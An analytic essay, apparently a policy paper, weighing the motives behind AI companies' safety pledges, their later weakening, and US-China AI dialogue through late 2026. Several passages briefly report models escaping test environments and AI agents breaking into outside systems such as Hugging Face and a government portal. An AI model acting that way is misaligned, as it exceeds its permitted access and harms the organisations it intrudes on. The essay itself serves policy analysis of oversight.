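A company that only wants credit could write the same clause. It would win praise when it published strict rules, and would have a respectable excuse to relax them if they became expensive. In the climate experiments, conditional pledges won less support from foreign publics than unconditional ones, so this company would prefer a condition that few people notice. A company that wants to constrain a rival could also use the clause to threaten to drop its own safeguards if any rival does.

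The terms of an escape clause may be more informative than the fact that it exists. Under the ABM Treaty, a party had to give six months' notice and say which events justified its departure. Anthropic only has to publish a revised policy by the day the revision takes effect. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. Neither company lets an outsider decide whether its competitors' conduct meets the clause's condition.

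Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted online, was more favorable about the structure of the new rules. It still concluded they were not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not say how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### How the rules changed

Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer quoted the sentence when Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the change, describes the original promise as covering both development and deployment. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so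 if other developers did not make similar commitments, but many readers took the promise as unconditional.

The table gives some of the main revisions at the three companies.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Some safeguards may depend on what other developers do | They help society much less unless others adopt them |
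| March 2025 | Anthropic | New thresholds for weapons programmes and automated AI research | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change if a competitor releases a riskier system | Competitors' releases may change the risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by employees was not the main danger at that level |
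| February 2026 | Anthropic | No more general promise to pause | One developer's pause could make the world less safe |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | A rewrite of the whole framework begins | Models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds |

Anthropic attributes its February 2026 rewrite to a "collective action problem", but says the situation it fears, in which careless developers overtake a cautious one, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise because of what rivals might do, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something. Anthropic could reply that changing an unrealistic promise early is more honest than waiting until it becomes inconvenient.

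In return, Anthropic offered more disclosure, and it presented the new version as a way to increase transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes risk reports, aims to have outsiders review them, and will pay a third party about once a year to check its "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The policy is therefore easier to check but commits the company to less. That would suit a company that wanted credit or one that hoped to reassure its rivals.

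Besides competition, the main reason companies give for changing their rules is that they now understand the risks better. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of its changes, and some of them do seem to reflect learning. In 2024, for instance, it stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between tests because its methods could not measure one reliably. But it also admitted then that its latest tests had been three days late, and it doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months. Its explanation, that the extra days had produced better tests, is reasonable. However, a treaty member that missed a deadline could not change the treaty on its own to extend it.

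### The July 2026 review

The experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute in July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios reported that the experts called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

In an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, said that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same, and that OpenAI had attached similar conditions. She said Google DeepMind and Meta had voided their pledges entirely. Her account is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which also promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. In April, Anthropic added a reminder that it might pause in any other circumstances. Google DeepMind's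 original promise, from May 2024, let the company either put work on hold or take other precautions, so it was looser than a pledge to pause.

Axios noted that several of the seven reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. But the finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can check it by comparing the published versions.

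The grades may also partly reflect how much evidence the reviewers had about each company. The four companies that did not answer the institute's questionnaire, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received the four lowest scores. Mistral objected that the review penalises companies that release open models, to which customers can add their own safeguards.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described the companies as having "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. Anthropic, at least, announced its rewrite and published its reasons, which is closer to using an adjustment clause or withdrawing than to cheating. But a company that openly leaves a treaty-like promise can still keep some of the credit it earned by making it.

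All four companies loosened the promise that could hurt them most, which was to stop without waiting for their rivals. Companies also tightened several rules. Anthropic gave the trust that helps govern it the power to request outside reviews, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. Better knowledge alone could explain why some rules were tightened and others loosened, but competition better explains why all four companies loosened the same promise, although they could have learned the same lesson at about the same time.

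The reviewers also examined the companies' recent calls for a coordinated pause. No company was willing to go first, and none had defined what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether the trigger had been met. A company with a stability motive might well refuse to go first, but it would have much less reason to leave the trigger undefined, because a clear trigger would help it hold its rivals to the agreement.

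### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

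Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" have four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
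3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord created no new legal requirements and set no penalty, though the companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Huang came close to stating a reputational motive when he said that "Safety is how trust is earned".

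The signatories gave these reasons at or around a public ceremony, so the reasons are weak evidence of what the companies privately wanted. The timing is only slightly better evidence. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Those incidents could have strengthened either a reputational motive, since the companies had lost public trust, or a safety motive, since they had learned that their models were harder to contain than they had thought.

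Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 White House pledge but not the accord. Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports why. The companies may have wanted to avoid outside auditors, objected to the wording, or not been asked. Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles two months later, so it had not turned against voluntary pledges in general.

A meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland produced ten principles for AI, including that humans should remain in control of it. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. It is unclear whether they are bound by the principles, and principles this general are hard to break, so compliance will reveal little about motives.

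The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

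We can use these deadlines as a rare test of motives by writing down what each motive predicts before the companies act. A company that signed for approval should meet the December deadlines, since its audience can easily see whether it has announced a team, an auditor and a timetable. It would care less about the January standards, which it writes itself and can keep private. A company that signed for stability should want to know whether its rivals' audits are serious, so it might press for common standards or for auditors to publish their findings. A company that wants to constrain its rivals would press for standards that it already meets and they do not.

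### Signatures and lobbying

A company may sign a voluntary pledge to prevent a law or to prepare for one, and its lobbying can help show which.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is only partly voluntary. A company may refuse to sign, but it still has to obey the EU's AI Act, and signing is a way to show that it does. In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

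| Company | White House accord, 2026 | EU code, 2025 | Positions on outside checks or binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Amodei proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access" |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Funded political committees against state AI rules |
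| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Backed a House bill on outside evaluators, while its president funded a group opposed to regulation |
| xAI | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only | Musk proposed that companies test one another's models |

Meta's record fits a company that accepts promises without penalties and avoids those a regulator might enforce. But its objection to the EU code may have been sincere, since a company can support safety measures and still dislike a particular legal text. Mistral signed the whole code yet received the lowest score in the July review, which counts against any simple link between signing and performance.

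OpenAI's position is the most divided. The company backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). But Brockman, its president, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had helped to fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that began with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the committee's aim as discouraging AI regulation. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but a company whose president opposes regulation may not support it for long. The bill may also be less demanding than it sounds, since Transformer reported in December that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

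The timing again fits more than one motive. By October, Leading the Future was reporting no new donations and faced voters who wanted regulation. A company that cares about its reputation would change its position as public opinion changed. But OpenAI had just seen its own models break into other companies' systems, which could have persuaded its leaders that voluntary rules were not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic may also expect new laws and want to help write them. LaCasse notes that both published proposals shortly before Democrats take control of Congress.

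Support for binding rules does not show that a company is sincere, because a law would also restrain its rivals. A company might want that whether its motive is stability or constraining rivals. Musk's proposal might help a company that trails the leaders, because the company's staff would get to examine the leaders' models before release. A company's support for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

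Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as common measurement standards and a requirement to fix any failures. A company could therefore support outside evaluation to gain credit while opposing the rules that would make it effective. The July reviewers complained that the reassuring public statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

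### When restraint was expensive

OpenAI's response to its security failures in 2026 is the best recent test of whether a company will hold back even if its rivals don't. In August it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

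These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without requiring its rivals to do the same. It also applied its existing rules while rewriting them. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI formally rated Astra as its first model at the critical level and said it needed stronger safeguards. A company that wanted only easy approval would have been tempted to wait for the new rules and give Astra a lower rating.

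However, OpenAI paused while the public was watching. It said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but the breach gave it a strong reason to look careful. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company was less cautious when the public could not see the risk, as we would expect if it was protecting its reputation. But the executives may instead have thought the warnings were exaggerated until the incidents changed their minds.

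In November OpenAI admitted outside assessors, which was more than the accord called for by that date. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which work under rules on secure access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI set up the pilot itself, so its acceptance of the assessors is weak evidence of its motive.

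Anthropic has also kept a promise at a large cost. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its general promise to pause, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. Krishan points out that Anthropic's limits cover only fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so they still allow its models to help people choose targets. The refusal may also have won the company admirers, but it is hard to argue that Anthropic keeps only the promises that cost it nothing. Refusing kept its own models out of uses it objected to, even if a competitor supplied the Pentagon instead, whereas it believed that a pause would achieve little if its competitors continued.

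OpenAI now makes the same argument about competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company called for common limits on how far new systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The August pause shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work alone for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about a long pause, because the competitive disadvantage grows with time and the public attention that helped justify the August pause may not last.

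## The United States and China: official statements set against conduct

The common limits that OpenAI proposes would achieve little if Chinese developers were free to ignore them. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They have not agreed to limit chips, models or weapons, or to admit inspectors, so both sides have very little yet to comply with or violate. Almost all the evidence about their motives consists of their public statements and what they did afterwards.

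### What the governments wrote down

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as mostly "setting up the table", with no concrete results. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another round of talks.

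After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to resume talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

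President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later the same week. Each government then published its own account of the results: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
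| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The countries agreed to establish one | The same |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The main disagreement is over the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", as IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. The Chinese text does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Either China broke an easy promise within a day, it never made the promise, or the promise covered only some documents. Outsiders can't tell which, because the two governments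 issued separate texts. This uncertainty would matter much more for a limit on training runs than it does for a name.

Such differences are not unusual. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found that the White House named rare earths after the May summit, but China's main diplomatic account did not.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. In one sentence of the Russian edition, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two sides agreed on.

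### What officials only said

Bessent described the most specific commitment on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since it might allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. Bessent's interview is the only known source for the commitment, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

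Trump's own remarks on AI are mixed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails at Shenzhen, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned there that regulation could hamper innovation. On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi, standing next to him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

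It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. IANS thought the promise referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month or said that the incident channel is open.

### Why China might want an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants to use AI arms control to constrain its rivals, because it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also think China intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey it.

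Dodge and Hochberg infer these aims from China's position in the race, its record on trade agreements, and earlier treaty violations by Germany and the Soviet Union. This evidence doesn't depend on how China behaves under an AI agreement, so the argument is not circular, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want from such an agreement. The Soviet record was also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, as the ABM Treaty shows.

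They published in July 2026, so we can check their account against later events. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter regulation of frontier development and argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China. A government that mainly wanted to slow the leader should have welcomed this. Instead, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" designed to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But Amodei had also said that China must not become the dominant AI power, which gave Beijing a reason to reject his proposal whatever it thought of slowing AI development.

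China then accepted a dialogue and a channel, neither of which slows anyone's AI development. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that their argument is about binding limits, which nobody has yet offered China.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the May summit, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any claim about what China wants. It recommends talking but signing nothing, because a treaty can fail in two ways. A party can leave openly and build what it likes, as Japan did when it abandoned the naval limits in 1934, or it can stay and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. In both cases, the parties that complied had planned their forces around the limits. The institute thinks both dangers are greater for AI because others would struggle to tell a compliant research programme from a non-compliant one. It would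 prefer something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the September agreement is close to that.

This is a good argument against an agreement nobody can verify, but a weaker one against an agreement with the kinds of checks engineers have proposed for computing clusters. The institute doesn't discuss those checks.

Many Chinese experts give a different reason, that both countries fear the same accidents. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University distinguishes competition over chips and models from shared risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. It also warns that small groups could gain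 biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, which it argues would benefit neither country.

This is a stability motive, and some American experts share the analysis. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its unofficial talks with Tsinghua to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". But Sun, Xiao and the text on cyber incidents all come from one research centre, so they aren't three independent sources, and none of them represents the government. A government that wanted to appear responsible would also want its scholars to make this argument in the state press.

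Roytburg suggests such a reputation motive. Xi's words about human control were almost the same as those of speakers at the UN Security Council a day earlier. His words let China present itself as the responsible power while its host was rejecting new rules.

### Why the United States might want one

The American proposal for incident notices is the best evidence of a stability motive in Washington. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain what had happened.

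Other officials have stressed keeping the American lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent said after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Keeping the lead is compatible with a channel that imposes no limits, because such a channel can warn of accidents without affecting the lead.

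*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay from before the May summit, presents a strategic version of this. It argues that there will be no credible conversation about controls until China has comparable models, as with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. It recommends that the United States establish norms while it is ahead. One example is a pause whenever a new model crosses an agreed threshold, to let defenders catch up. China would also have to observe the pause if its models took the lead. A government following this advice would look like a stability-seeker now, but its offer would depend on its position in the race.

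Domestic politics is a third possible motive. The September agreement followed weeks of public alarm after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Bessent listed the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. But on the day of a summit, Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A president who wanted credit for making AI safer would not have written that then. Trump may instead have been appealing to people who dislike regulation. Or he and Bessent may want different things, in which case there is no single American motive.

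In the weeks before the September summit, Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Beijing thought Amodei's warnings would help the United States. The same slowdown cannot leave each country behind the other, so at least one government had misjudged the effect or was saying what it thought people at home wanted to hear.

### Chips before and after the summits

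American chip policy loosened and then tightened. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that Nvidia had reportedly shipped none by the time of the Beijing summit. China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

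On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. They do not violate the September agreement, which does not mention chips.

The new rules are consistent with a wish to stay ahead. They also fit a fear of misuse, since Bessent was complaining that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. The rules came during a scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, which gave the administration a political reason to look strict.

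Chinese conduct is just as hard to interpret. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, yet Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy. China may be holding out for better chips, or it may want to force its companies to buy Chinese chips. Either way, China is trying to catch up by strengthening its own industry, and it could do that whether or not it also hoped to slow the United States.

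### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 member countries. No major Western democracy joined. China promotes it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

Dodge and Hochberg regard the organisation as an attempt to write the rules and to spread technology to China and its allies while delaying the leader. They note that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this criticism. Some evidence supports their view. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned at the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls.

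But an organisation that spreads AI is poorly suited to slowing it down. It could hurt American companies by giving their customers cheaper alternatives, though that is ordinary commercial competition. The launch fits a reputation motive at least as well, with the governments of developing countries as the audience. It is weak evidence of a stability motive, because sharing models more widely does little to prevent the misuse that the Tsinghua scholars fear. A better test of that motive would be whether the organisation adopts a safety rule that is expensive for Chinese developers.

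### Rules at home

A government that fears accidents should also act to prevent them at home. Four days after Xi left Washington, six American companies signed the voluntary White House accord. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the administration also informally pressured Anthropic to disable two of its strongest models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Disabling them was expensive for an American company, so the pressure suggests a real fear of misuse, but it also kept the models away from a rival.

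China has regulated AI for longer than the United States. Since 2023 it has required companies to assess the security of many public chatbots and register them with the authorities, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. These rules predate the 2026 talks and mostly concern what the public sees, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI. A new duty to report dangerous incidents to the government would be stronger evidence, because officials need to know about accidents before they can warn Washington.

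### Signatures at summits

The table lists some of the international texts that the two governments have signed or refused.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, 2024 | Led one, supported the other | Led one, supported the other |
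| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Refused |
| Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Refused | Refused |
| G20 Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, 2026 | Signed | Signed |

In Paris, about 60 countries and organisations signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and he warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two governments raised different objections, but an observer who saw only the missing signatures might have assumed they had the same motive.

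The United States signed the Seoul blueprint under Biden, but five months later, under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement. The Trump administration does not refuse all agreements, however. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the administration and China both signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting that the United States hosted.

China signed all the civilian texts in the table and refused the two most recent military ones. Those refusals are a reason for caution about Bessent's account of Shenzhen, since he described a commitment of the kind that China had twice declined to put in writing. They are not conclusive, because the Biden administration did obtain a Chinese commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons, according to China Books Review.

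None of these texts limits what a country may build, so a country gives up almost nothing by signing one. China's longer list of signatures on civilian texts therefore doesn't show that it would accept a stricter agreement.

### Facts that fit more than one motive

| Conduct | Motives it fits | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The United States proposes incident notices | Stability, or a wish to learn about Chinese failures | The view that Washington sees no shared danger |
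| China accepts a channel without limits | Stability or reputation | The view that China will only join an agreement that slows its rival |
| China launches its own AI organisation | Rival constraint or reputation | Little |
| The United States tightens chip controls before a summit | Rival constraint, fear of misuse, or domestic politics | The view that it puts good relations first |
| China twice refuses to sign texts on military AI | Rival constraint, or a wish to keep military secrets | The view that China signs anything that improves its image |
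| Neither government defines an incident | Reputation, or simply a lack of time | Little |

The third column is more useful. The evidence so far rules out some extreme views of each government, but it doesn't identify either government's main motive.

### What each motive predicts for the incident channel

The channel could provide better evidence over the next year if people write down their predictions now. Sun suggests that the governments name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require a notice, and arrange regular meetings between officials and technical experts. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that covers only shared risks, such as malfunctions, theft by outsiders and loss of control. Officials would exchange routine messages so that the system works in an emergency, and would deal separately with attacks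 by either government.

| What to look for by December 2027 | Stability motive | Rival-constraint motive | Reputation motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident, and a named office | Agrees to both within months | Wants a definition that mostly covers the rival's failures | Is content with the announcement |
| Technical meetings between summits | Holds them regularly | Attends while it learns more than it reveals | Holds them mainly when leaders meet |
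| Warnings about its own accidents | Sends them if the other country could suffer | Sends few, but complains about the rival's | Sends them only once the accident is public |
| A new dispute over chips | Keeps the channel open | Suspends it, or asks for concessions | Does whatever looks best at home |

The two governments may have different motives, so it makes sense to score each one separately. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, China will ask for detailed notices, send few of its own, and press for the talks to move on to limits. If the danger the R Street Institute describes is real, negotiators will start turning the dialogue into binding commitments before anyone can verify them.

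The row on chip disputes is probably the easiest to observe. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping any talks on export controls separate from those on AI risks, so an attempt to combine them would be informative. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. It finds that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. China presumably still wanted to avoid collisions at sea during that time, so suspending AI talks would be some evidence against a stability motive, but not proof.

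A government's warning about its own accident would reveal the most about its motive, because sending one is embarrassing and may expose secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three motives are equally likely, and that a government with a stability motive has a 60 percent chance of sending such a warning within a year, compared with 20 percent for the other two. A warning would raise the probability of a stability motive from 33 to 60 percent, and a year without one would lower it to 20 percent. But governments may keep these warnings secret, and if the public hears about only half of them, a year with no publicly known warning would lower the probability only to 28 percent.

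The channel could also fail for reasons unrelated to motive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Before the September talks, one consultant expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but neither government's account of the results contains such a definition. If the channel is still unused in December 2027, that alone would not show that either side was insincere, because one or both governments may never have given an office the staff and authority to run it.
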